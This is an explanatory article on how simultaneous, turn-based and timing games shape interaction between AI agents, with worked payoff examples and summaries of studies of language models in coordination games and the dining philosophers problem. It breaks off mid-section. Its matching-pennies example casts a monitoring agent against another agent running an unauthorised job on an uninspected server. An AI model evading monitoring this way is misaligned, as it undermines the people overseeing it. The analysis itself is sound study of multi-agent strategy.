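# Simultaneous, turn-based and timing games, and how the order of moves shapes interaction between AI agents

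## How simultaneous, turn-based and timing games differ

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Most of the theory concerns players who each choose in their own interest, and for such players the order and timing of choices are crucial to the outcome (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*). In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. In a turn-based (or sequential) game, the players take turns, and in a timing game, they decide for themselves when to act. Two players with the same options and payoffs can reach different outcomes in each kind of game.

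According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists want the theory to cover any kind of agent, including bees and countries. The agent only needs to have alternatives and to choose among them in a way that usually fits some ranking of the outcomes. Software that bids, schedules or negotiates can meet that requirement. Turocy and von Stengel listed automated bargaining over network bandwidth among the theory's possible uses.

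### The parts of a game

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player at every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants that outcome, for whatever reason.

Suppose two software agents have to exchange data and must each pick a file format. Format A suits Agent 1's tools and format B suits Agent 2's, but either format beats a mismatch, which leaves both with nothing. A payoff table sets this out, with Agent 1's payoff first in each cell:

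| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The standard notion of a solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both agents picking A is an example, because an agent that switched alone would drop to 0. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) illustrates the idea with a large population for each role, whose members are repeatedly matched at random across roles and almost never face the same opponent twice. If everyone in a given role comes to always do the same thing, and nobody's experience gives them a reason to change, the populations have reached a Nash equilibrium. The definition doesn't guarantee that real players will reach an equilibrium, or that a game has only one.

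A player can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. For example, an agent might draw a random number so that it picks A with probability 0.7. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

Randomising changes what payoff numbers mean. Osborne (2000) warns in *An Introduction to Game Theory* that when outcomes are certain, payoffs show only the order of a player's preferences, so 0, 1 and 100 carry the same information as 0, 100 and 101. When outcomes depend on chance, a player has to compare average payoffs, so the sizes of the gaps between payoffs also matter.

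### One set of payoffs, two trees

A payoff table doesn't show the order of moves, so it suits games in which each player chooses an action before knowing what the others have chosen. To show who moves when and who knows what, theorists draw a game tree, a diagram that branches wherever a player has to choose and has payoffs at the ends of its branches.

If Agent 1 picks its format before Agent 2 does, the game can be drawn as a tree. The tree splits into A and B at Agent 1's choice, and each branch splits again at Agent 2's choice. The four endings have the same pairs of payoffs as the table.

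If Agent 2 can see what Agent 1 picked, we can solve the game by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. Agent 2 gets 1 for matching A, 2 for matching B, and 0 for not matching, so it will match either choice. Agent 1 knows this, so it picks A, which gives it 2, rather than B, which gives it 1.

Hiding Agent 1's choice from Agent 2 leaves the branches and payoffs unchanged, but Agent 2 can no longer tell which of the two forks it has reached. The two forks now form a single information set, which is a set of situations a player cannot tell apart when it has to choose. Diagrams show this with an oval or a dotted line around the forks. Backward induction can no longer start, because A is the better reply at one fork and B at the other, and Agent 2 has to make the same choice at both. Although Agent 1 still comes first in the diagram, the game is strategically the same as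 the one in the table.

The two trees also show how an action differs from a strategy. An action is a single move, such as picking A, while a strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every information set at which the player might have to choose. When Agent 2 can see Agent 1's format, it has four strategies: always pick A, always pick B, match Agent 1, or do the opposite. When it can't, only the first two remain, and each strategy is just a single action.

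Complete plans can include threats. Agent 2 might announce that it will use B no matter what. If Agent 1 believes this, its best reply is B. The resulting pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, because Agent 1 would get 0 by switching to A and Agent 2 already has its favourite outcome. But if Agent 1 did choose A, Agent 2 would get 0 by sticking to B when it could get 1. A Nash equilibrium can depend on a bluff like this because play never reaches the point where Agent 2 would have to carry out its threat.

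Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats. It is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point the game could reach. In the tree with visible moves, only the result found by backward induction meets this condition. Agent 2's threat would not be empty if Agent 2 could back it with a commitment, which is a choice or a rule for choosing that its maker can no longer change.

### Three questions that separate the structures

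Simultaneous, turn-based and timing games differ in whether a player can see another's move before choosing its own, whether the rules or the players set the order of moves, and whether a player's payoff depends on when it acts as well as on what it does.

In a **simultaneous game**, each player chooses without knowing the others' choices, even if they choose at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two rival firms planning marketing campaigns. One commits months before the other, but the game is still simultaneous because neither knows what the other has decided.

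In a **turn-based game**, the rules fix an order of moves, and players who move later see the earlier moves. Chess is the usual example, but its pieces and rules alone don't make it turn-based. If two isolated players called out their moves for a common board without hearing each other, they would be playing a simultaneous game very different from ordinary chess.

In a **timing game** the players choose when to act, and payoffs depend on when, or in what order, they do. Laraki, Solan and Vieille (2003), in *Continuous-time Games of Timing*, give a spare definition. A pure (non-random) strategy is just a time to act, with "never" as one of the options. The game ends as soon as anyone acts, and the payoffs depend on who acted first and at what time. With two players, three payoff functions describe the whole game. If player 1 plans to act at time t₁ and player 2 at time t₂, then player 1 receives

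- L(t₁) if t₁ < t₂, because player 1 led;
- F(t₂) if t₂ < t₁, because player 1 followed;
- S(t₁) if t₁ = t₂, because they tied.

The smallest example in their paper is a dollar lying between two players. Whoever grabs it alone gets 1 and the other gets nothing, but if both grab at the same instant, each loses 1. The dollar's value stays the same while it lies there, so apart from any impatience, only the order of the grabs matters. In other timing games, the time at which a player acts also matters. Laraki and colleagues mention the duel, in which two players with one bullet each walk towards each other. Their aim improves with every step, so a player who fires early may well miss.

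Park and Smith (2008) note that economists sort timing models into waiting games, where each player gains when another acts first, and preemption games, where each player gains by acting just before another. These two classes don't cover every case. Two firms racing to bring out a new technology, for example, each want to be first but also have a reason to wait while the product improves.

Many real situations combine these structures. The two firms might plan their marketing in secret and then compete openly on price, and if the best campaign depends on the later price competition, one has to analyse both stages as a single game. Players may also choose both what to do and when to do it. Kováč and Schmidt, in *Timing Games*, remark that much of the literature avoids this, either by imposing a sequence of actions or by studying timing where the action itself is trivial. McAdams (2011) takes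 a middle route, in which players choose the order of moves by committing openly to moving "early" or "late" before they play an ordinary two-by-two game.

### Three hard cases

If Agent 1 posts its choice in a sealed letter and Agent 2 chooses the next day without opening it, the game is still simultaneous. As with the marketing campaigns, neither agent knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The letter must be binding, however. If Agent 1 could learn Agent 2's choice and then swap the letter, it would be moving last, with full knowledge of Agent 2's move. Conversely, a game between two software agents is not simultaneous if one can read the other's output before finishing its own, though it can easily be mistaken for simultaneous when both start at the same moment.

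Suppose Agent 2 is told that Agent 1 has submitted its format, but not which format it chose. Whether the game counts as simultaneous depends on whether the agents could choose when to move. If the rules fixed the order, the notice adds nothing, because Agent 2 already knew that Agent 1 would have moved by now. Agent 2's information set still includes both of Agent 1's possible choices, so the game is simultaneous. If the agents could choose when to move, Agent 2 learns from the notice that Agent 1 is no longer waiting. The time of submission could even be a clue to the choice, if an agent tends to send its favourite format quickly and hesitate over the other one.

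Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, call a timing game "noisy" if each player can see whether the other has moved and revise its own plan accordingly. The game is "silent" if each player must commit to a time at the outset. A silent timing game is therefore a simultaneous game in which the actions are times, so what players can see is a separate question from whether timing affects payoffs.

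An online auction closes at 9 p.m., and until then everyone can see the highest bid and anyone can raise it. This is a timing game because bidders choose when to bid, and their choice determines how long rivals have to respond. A bid at noon leaves them nine hours, while a bid in the last second leaves them no time. If the deadline were the same but bids were hidden until then, it wouldn't matter when someone bid, and the auction would be simultaneous. If bidders took turns in a fixed order and heard the bids so far, it would be turn-based.

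### Five small games

Five two-player games are enough to show most of the effects of order and timing. One is the format choice, known in textbooks as the battle of the sexes. The other four can also arise between ordinary software agents.

**Prisoner's dilemma.** Two agents working for different companies query the same database. Each can cooperate by sending requests at a modest rate or defect by flooding the server. If both cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, it gets 14, while the other agent's requests time out and it gets 0. If both defect, the server slows down and each gets 4.

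In **Chicken**, two agents compete for the same hour on a shared processor. If both yield, they split the hour and each gets a payoff of 2. If only one insists, it gets 3 and the other gets the leftover time, worth 1. If both insist, the scheduler rejects both requests and each gets 0.

**Stag hunt.** Two coding agents each choose between rewriting a shared module and fixing small bugs. If both choose the rewrite, each gets a payoff of 4, but an agent that attempts it alone gets 0. Fixing bugs gives an agent 3 whatever the other does.

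**Matching pennies.** A monitoring agent has time to inspect only one of two servers tonight, and another agent will run an unauthorised job on one of them. The monitor wins if they pick the same server; otherwise, the other agent wins. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1.

In the table below Agent 1's payoff again comes first, and in matching pennies Agent 1 is the monitor.

| Game | Actions (X / Y) | Both X | Agent 1 X, Agent 2 Y | Agent 1 Y, Agent 2 X | Both Y |
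|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate / defect | 10, 10 | 0, 14 | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Format choice | A / B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Chicken | yield / insist | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt | joint project / safe task | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Matching pennies | server 1 / server 2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The ranking of the payoffs defines each game, and the story is only a way to remember it. Osborne's 2005 article and Turocy and von Stengel both give the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, while the table above uses 14, 10, 4 and 0, but the game is the same because the ranking is the same. The particular numbers matter when players randomise, or when they meet repeatedly and have to weigh a gain today against losses later.

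The payoffs also don't have to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two aid workers, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá, who must each nominate a city to an aid agency. Under certain donation rules, they face a prisoner's dilemma even though neither wants anything for herself. Likewise, a software agent built purely to serve its user can end up in any of these games with an agent built purely to serve someone else.

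## Simultaneous games: choosing without seeing the other's move

In a simultaneous game, a player can't see the other's move before choosing, so it has to respond to the move it expects. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, which one can find by working out each player's best reply to every choice the other might make. The prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies each have one equilibrium. The stag hunt, the format choice and Chicken each have three, so the players also have to coordinate on the same one.

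### Games with one equilibrium

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, an agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other agent does (14 rather than 10 if the other cooperates, 4 rather than 0 if it defects), so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then gets 4, when both could have had 10 by cooperating.

Most large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play a single round in this way. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, and all except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. The researchers then gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

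An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice is choosing between payoffs of 10 and 4. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence about the other player's, so it can recommend cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, and cooperating doesn't cause the other agent to cooperate.

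Kundu and colleagues turn the evidential view into an equilibrium concept. Let b be the probability that if one player switches strategy, the other makes the same switch. Suppose two agents with our payoffs both plan to cooperate. An agent that switches to defecting expects 4b + 14(1 − b), or 14 − 10b. This is more than the 10 it would get by cooperating only if b is below 0.4, so cooperation is stable when b is at least 0.4. At b = 0, the concept reduces to the Nash equilibrium. However, b is hard to know. In the experiments, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses, which carry no information about how the other player will act.

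In **matching pennies**, no pair of definite choices is stable, because whoever loses would rather have picked the other server. The only equilibrium is for each agent to pick each server with probability 1/2, which gives both an average payoff of 0. If the monitor inspected server 1 more than half the time, the other agent would always use server 2. Each draw must also stay private, because an opponent that could predict it would always win.

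### Games with several equilibria

The **stag hunt** has two pure (non-random) equilibria. If both agents choose the joint project, an agent that switches alone lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. If both choose the safe task, switching alone lowers it from 3 to 0.

An agent's better choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to join the project. If it puts that probability at p, joining has an expected payoff of 4p, while the safe task guarantees 3, so joining is better only when p is above 3/4. Two agents can therefore both prefer the joint project, and even know that they both prefer it, but still fix small bugs because neither is confident enough that the other will join. When p is exactly 3/4, the two options have the same expected payoff, so there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each agent joins with probability 3/4 and receives an average of 3, the same as from the safe task.

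The **format choice** has a mixed equilibrium as well as the two in which both agents pick the same format. A player is willing to randomise only between options that pay the same on average, so each agent's probabilities must make the other indifferent. If Agent 2 picks A with probability q, Agent 1 expects

- 2q from picking A;
- 1 − q from picking B.

These are equal when q = 1/3, so Agent 2 picks its own favourite, B, with probability 2/3. The same calculation for Agent 2 shows that Agent 1 must pick A with probability 2/3. They both pick A with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and both pick B with the same probability, so they agree in only 4/9 of cases. Each gets 2/3 of a point on average. Either agent would do better by always giving in, if the other knew it would, because agreeing on its less-liked format is worth 1 point.

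**Chicken** has two pure equilibria, in which one agent insists and the other yields. For the mixed equilibrium, let r be the probability that the other agent insists. Yielding then has an expected payoff of 2(1 − r) + r, or 2 − r, and insisting has an expected payoff of 3(1 − r). These are equal when r = 1/2, so in the mixed equilibrium both agents insist half the time, collide in 1/4 of cases and average 1.5 each.

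In the pure equilibria of the format choice and Chicken, the agents never mismatch or collide, but each equilibrium favours one agent, and the payoff table gives no reason to pick one over the other. In the mixed equilibria, both agents have the same expected payoff, but they sometimes choose different formats or collide.

### Why identical agents cannot break a tie

Two copies of a deterministic program produce the same output from the same input. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that such copies get the best possible payoff in a game that rewards matching and the worst in one that rewards differing. In Chicken, they can never reach an outcome where one insists and the other yields. They could still do reasonably well if both yield, which gets them 2 each, but they get nothing if both insist.

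In the format choice, whether the copies agree depends on how the input describes the options. If each copy reads about "your favourite" and "the other agent's favourite", any fixed rule makes them disagree, because both pick their own favourite or both pick the other's. If they read the same list of formats and pick the first, they agree.

Randomising only partly solves the problem. If two copies in Chicken each insist with probability r, the chance that one insists while the other yields is 2r(1 − r), which is never more than 1/2. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. For example, two agents that choose among eight targets with the same odds pick different targets with probability at most 7/8. If they have to clear all eight in four steps, two at a time, the chance of never colliding is at most 27%. The limit holds for any model, shared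 prompt or amount of randomness, as long as the agents draw independently from the same odds.

LLMs are not fully deterministic, but their answers are much more alike than people's. Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 models open-ended questions such as naming a city. They rewarded some participants for matching another participant and others for differing; a third group only had to give a valid answer. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer, with each model paired with a copy of itself:

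| Goal | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to the goal, and in their written reasoning they often mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but copies of the same model tended to choose the same one. Pairs of different models agreed only 9% of the time when they were trying to differ. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, helped the models differ but made them worse at matching.

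Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar split in payoff-table games. They told each of 13 models that it was playing a single round against a copy of itself, without communication. On their scale, −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly every game. Several of the other 11, all smaller models with downloadable weights, scored above 0 when the players had to choose the same action but below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones. Size didn't predict success among these smaller models. The two stronger models also ran on their providers' own systems, so the gap may not be due to ability alone.

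### Breaking the tie with a coin or a convention

The agents in the format choice can avoid mismatches if they both see the same coin toss and both pick A on heads and B on tails. On heads, Agent 2 would rather use B, but it expects Agent 1 to pick A, so it gets 1 by following the coin and 0 by ignoring it. Agent 1 is in the same position on tails, so neither gains by ignoring the coin. Each gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 1.5, which is more than twice the 2/3 each gets when they randomise separately.

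This is a correlated equilibrium, in which a random device gives each player an instruction and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. A Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies requires the players to randomise independently, and Sinishaw and colleagues note that dropping this requirement can raise the players' joint payoff. The device can send each player a private instruction, but for the format choice a public coin flip is enough.

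A coin can also settle Chicken. If Agent 1 insists only when the coin lands heads and Agent 2 only when it lands tails, they never collide, and each averages 2 rather than 1.5. But the agents must know which of them is Agent 1. Two identical programs that see the same coin and have no names or numbers to tell them apart will still make the same choice. The coin doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent gains by defecting whatever the coin shows.

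A convention does the same job without a random device. The agents might always use the format that comes first in the alphabet, or let the lower-numbered agent insist. Once both expect this, neither gains by breaking the rule alone. The drawback is that the same agent may benefit every time, whereas a coin shares the advantage. (Letting one agent move first in full view would also settle the matter, usually in the leader's favour.)

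A convention works only if both agents have the same one, and LLMs tend to assume conventions that their partners don't share. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off as a signal to a second agent, who guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 if the guess is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. The first agent can instead give up 5 to reveal the animal, for a safe total of 5. "On means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well, but the agents have had no chance to agree on either.

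Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for cat, so it coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2 guessed "dog" when it saw Gemini's light on, reasoning that this was the natural convention. Telling models that their partner was a copy made things worse. GPT-5.2's rate of paying to reveal the animal fell from about 75% to about 5%, and the rest of the time it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option without any help.

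Alphabetical order is fragile too. Cat comes before dog in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so agents that read the same task in different languages could apply the same rule and choose differently. Hayler and colleagues got the models to choose the safe option consistently by telling both agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. This guaranteed the pair 5, but they gave up the 10 they could have earned with an agreed signal.

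### The dining philosophers

Programmers have long faced the same problem when several programs share resources. The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra formalised in the 1960s. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, no forks are left and nobody can eat. This is a deadlock, in which every agent waits for something another agent holds.

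In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the philosophers. On each turn, a philosopher could grab its left or right fork, release what it held, or wait. It saw only its own two forks and its own state, including its meals so far. Any philosopher that got both forks automatically ate and put them back. The standard prompt asked the philosophers to avoid deadlock, maximize their total meals and share the meals fairly, so they had a common goal and only had to coordinate.

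In simultaneous mode, all five philosophers chose before seeing one another's moves for that timestep. If two reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher got it. In sequential mode, they moved in a fixed round-robin order and each saw the results of earlier moves. The researchers tested five models and a baseline that picked legal actions at random, with 20 to 30 episodes per condition and up to 30 timesteps per episode. These are the deadlock rates without communication, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

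| Player | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random actions | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

In simultaneous mode, four of the models deadlocked more often than random play, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. This fits the account of identical agents above, since even sensible reasoning causes more deadlocks than random choice if it leads every philosopher to the same fork. However, GPT-5.2's interval overlaps with that of random play, and most of the models' intervals overlap with one another, so the table doesn't establish a ranking.

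A fixed order removed deadlock for four of the six players. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still deadlocked because they waited too much. In its deadlocked episodes, Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with about 11% for Gemini in the same mode. Claude's philosophers mostly ran out of time in a standoff, without forming the classic circle in which each philosopher holds one fork. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted these timeouts as deadlocks.

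The timeout rule is unclear. The main text of *DPBench* counts an episode as a deadlock if some philosophers haven't reached a target number of meals by the end. Yet Gemini has a reported deadlock rate of 0% in sequential mode, where it averaged fewer than two meals per episode across all five philosophers. An appendix describes a looser rule, under which a timeout means no progress at all, which fits these figures better. The 0% results therefore show that the philosophers avoided getting stuck, but not that they all ate. GPT-5.2, the most productive model in sequential mode, had about a quarter as many meals per timestep there as in simultaneous mode.

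The researchers then tried to fix simultaneous mode for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 5.0% | 0.585 |
| Prompt to wait at random before grabbing | 0% | 0.275 |
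| Prompt with a fixed grab order | 0% | 0.733 |

One round of messages is itself a simultaneous game, because the philosophers announce their plans without seeing one another's. With three rounds, they can read the first announcements and revise their plans before acting. Their announcements weren't binding, but they matched the eventual action 76% of the time. Letting the philosophers remember the last few timesteps didn't help, and the deadlock rate was still 85% or 90%.

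Under the grab-order convention, even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers take their left fork first. Philosophers 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them, and whoever fails to get it waits without a fork. The five therefore can't all hold one fork each, which prevents the circle of waiting. This rule produced the most meals of any five-philosopher condition, 22 in every episode, but divided them least equally. The tie rule, which always favours lower numbers, may partly explain the unequal division.

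The exact rates are only a rough guide. Each alternative prompt and each longer discussion had only 20 episodes, all with one model, and 0 deadlocks in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. The scoring also counts a deadlock as soon as every philosopher holds one fork, even though one of them could still release it on the next turn. A different tie-breaking rule could change the rates. All five developers have since released newer models.

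Deadlock was also much less common with more philosophers. When their number rose from five to ten, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%, Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7%, and that of random play from 13.3% to 0%. Ten philosophers who always made identical choices would deadlock as often as five, so this drop suggests that the copies' choices vary somewhat. With more philosophers, it is more likely that at least one will break the pattern.

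No one seems to have directly replicated DPBench yet. The closest later test is DivvyBench, in which Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model clear eight targets in ten steps without exchanging messages. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one agent picked it, and in another, only if both did. The main experiments used only Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the pair succeeded in 97% of episodes when they had to pick the same target, but in only 41% when they had to pick different ones.

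With randomness turned off, the two copies failed every episode that required splitting up, even when one was called "Leader" and the other "Follower". Asking each copy to predict the other's move raised success at splitting up to 73%, but lowered success at picking the same target to 87%. The pair did best, succeeding in at least 99% of episodes in both versions, when each agent was told to work out a division of labour for the whole team from the scene and the roles, and then do its own part. They had ten steps, though, which left room for mistakes. About 15% of their steps still achieved nothing when they had to split up, and agents that play only once have no spare steps to recover.

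## Turn-based games: leading, following and being observed

When one agent moves first and the other sees the move, the first agent can work out the other's reply to each of its options before choosing. This reasoning, called backward induction, gives a single outcome in each of the five games, though the leader doesn't always benefit.

### The five games with a visible first move

In the **format choice**, as shown earlier, Agent 1 leads with A and Agent 2 matches it, which gives them 2 and 1.

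In Chicken, a follower that sees the leader insist gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so it yields. If the leader yields, the follower insists. The leader therefore gets 3 by insisting and 1 by yielding, so it insists.

In the **stag hunt**, once the leader has started the joint project, the follower gets 4 by joining and 3 by fixing bugs. The leader can therefore expect the follower to join, so both get 4. The follower can see what the leader did, which removes the doubt that could keep both on the safe task in the simultaneous game.

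In **matching pennies**, the follower always wins. If the monitor inspects first, the other agent runs its job on the uninspected server. Choosing a server at random doesn't help the leader, because the follower sees which one was chosen.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, the follower still gets more by defecting, whatever the leader did. The leader would get 0 by cooperating, so it defects too. A follower's promise to return cooperation is not credible unless the follower can commit to it before the leader moves.

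The table sets these results beside the simultaneous equilibria, with Agent 1's payoff first:

| Game | Simultaneous | Agent 1 leads | Agent 2 leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Format choice | 2, 1 or 1, 2; mixed 2/3, 2/3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Chicken | 3, 1 or 1, 3; mixed 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 or 3, 3; mixed 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Matching pennies | mixed 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

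If the agents toss a coin for the lead in the format choice, each averages (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. They got the same average when a shared coin determined the format, but here the coin only determines who goes first. In Chicken, tossing for the lead gives each agent an average of 2.

An agent that always had to follow would get 1 in both games. In the format choice, this is better than the 2/3 it would average in the mixed equilibrium, but in Chicken it is worse than the mixed-equilibrium average of 1.5. A permanent follower in Chicken might therefore prefer to go back to simultaneous moves.

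These results assume that the follower picks its best reply. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability e:

- In the format choice, the leader expects 2(1 − e) from A and 1 − e from B, so A is better however error-prone the follower is.
- In Chicken, insisting gives 3(1 − e) and yielding gives (1 − e) + 2e, or 1 + e, so the leader should insist only if e is below 1/2.
- In the stag hunt, the project gives 4(1 − e) against a safe 3, so e has to be below 1/4.

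The stag hunt is the game in which both agents gain when the second can see the first's move, but it is also the one where the leader most needs a reliable follower. Real agents can be poor followers. In DPBench, two of the five language models still deadlocked often when the dining philosophers took turns.

### Committing to a move, or to the odds

Economists call a leader of this kind a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed competition between firms that move one after the other. Suppose two firms can produce a good at no cost, and its price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose simultaneously, which economists call Cournot competition, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm goes first with an output of q, the other's best reply is (12 − q)/2, so the leader earns q(12 − q)/2, which is highest when q is 6. The follower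 then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

If the leader could still change its output after the follower had settled on 3, it would earn more by cutting back from 6 to 4.5. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) names the two conditions for leadership to work: the leader can't backtrack, and the follower sees the commitment before moving.

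A commitment can even make it worthwhile to choose an option that would always be inferior in the simultaneous game. Suppose one agent labels data for another. The labeller can work quickly or carefully, and the buyer can check the labels or trust them. The payoffs below, with the labeller's first, come from an example by Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*:

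| | Buyer checks | Buyer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeller is quick** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Labeller is careful** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The labeller gets 1 more from quick work than from careful work, whatever the buyer does. In the simultaneous game it therefore works quickly, the buyer checks, and the labeller gets 2. But if the labeller can visibly commit to careful work, the buyer's best reply is to trust it, and the labeller gets 3. Announcing careful work without a binding commitment would fail, because the leader would gain by backing out, and the follower would expect this and ignore the announcement. Conitzer explains this for the same game with all the leader's payoffs lowered by 1.

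The labeller can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose it commits to treating each batch carefully with probability c, and the buyer knows c but not which batches were treated carefully. The buyer expects c from trusting and 1 − c from checking, so it trusts when c is above 1/2. The labeller then averages 3c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − c, so it wants the lowest c at which the buyer still trusts. With c at 0.51 it gets 3.49, and as c falls towards 1/2 its payoff approaches 3.5. At exactly 1/2 the buyer is indifferent, and in the subgame-perfect equilibrium it trusts. The buyer's average payoff falls from 1 to 1/2.

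This works only if the buyer learns the odds but not the outcome of each draw. If the buyer could see which batches were careful, it would trust those and check the rest. The labeller would then average 3 on careful batches and 2 on quick ones, so it could do no better than being careful every time.

The same distinction matters in matching pennies, where a monitor that commits to one server loses, but one that commits to choosing each server with probability 1/2, and hides the draw, averages 0, as in the simultaneous game. Conitzer shows that in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best mixed strategies to commit to are the Nash equilibrium strategies. He also notes that mixed commitments have been applied directly in security. An attacker may be able to learn how often a guard visits each building without knowing where the guard will be tonight.

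To compute the best mixed commitment, one can find the leader's best odds among those that make each of the follower's options a best reply, then choose the odds that give the leader the most. In the labelling game, odds that lead the buyer to check give the labeller at most 2, while odds that lead it to trust give up to 3.5, so the best commitment gives the labeller 3.5. Finding the best odds for each option is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently even when it is large. No comparably efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game.

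In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that leadership is an advantage in two-player games with finitely many actions. If the leader can commit to a mixed strategy and the follower always gives a best reply, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. The theorem compares these payoffs as sets because ties can produce several equilibrium payoffs for the leader.

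*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives an easy proof that a leader who commits can do at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, by merging the linear programs into one. In words, the argument takes any correlated equilibrium and groups its cases by the instruction the follower receives. Within each group, the leader plays each action with a fixed probability, and the follower's instruction is a best reply to those probabilities. The leader's overall payoff is an average across the groups, so at least one group gives it that average or more, and the leader can commit to the probabilities in that group. In the format choice, for example, Agent 1 averages 1.5 with the shared coin but gets 2 every time if it commits to A, its action on heads.

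The guarantee doesn't protect the follower, and most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. The guarantee also requires a leader that can commit to any strategy. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders that can only commit to staying within certain sets of actions. If those sets are separate ranges that together cover all the options, the leader's payoff lies between its simultaneous and Stackelberg payoffs, which are 16 and 18 for the firm above. With other sets, the leader can get less than its lowest payoff from simultaneous play. An agent that can commit only partly may therefore be better off unable to commit at all.

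### When the follower may misread the move

Leadership also depends on the follower seeing the move correctly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first-mover advantage. To illustrate this with the labelling game, suppose the labeller must commit to quick or careful work, and the buyer reads its choice in a log that is wrong 1% of the time.

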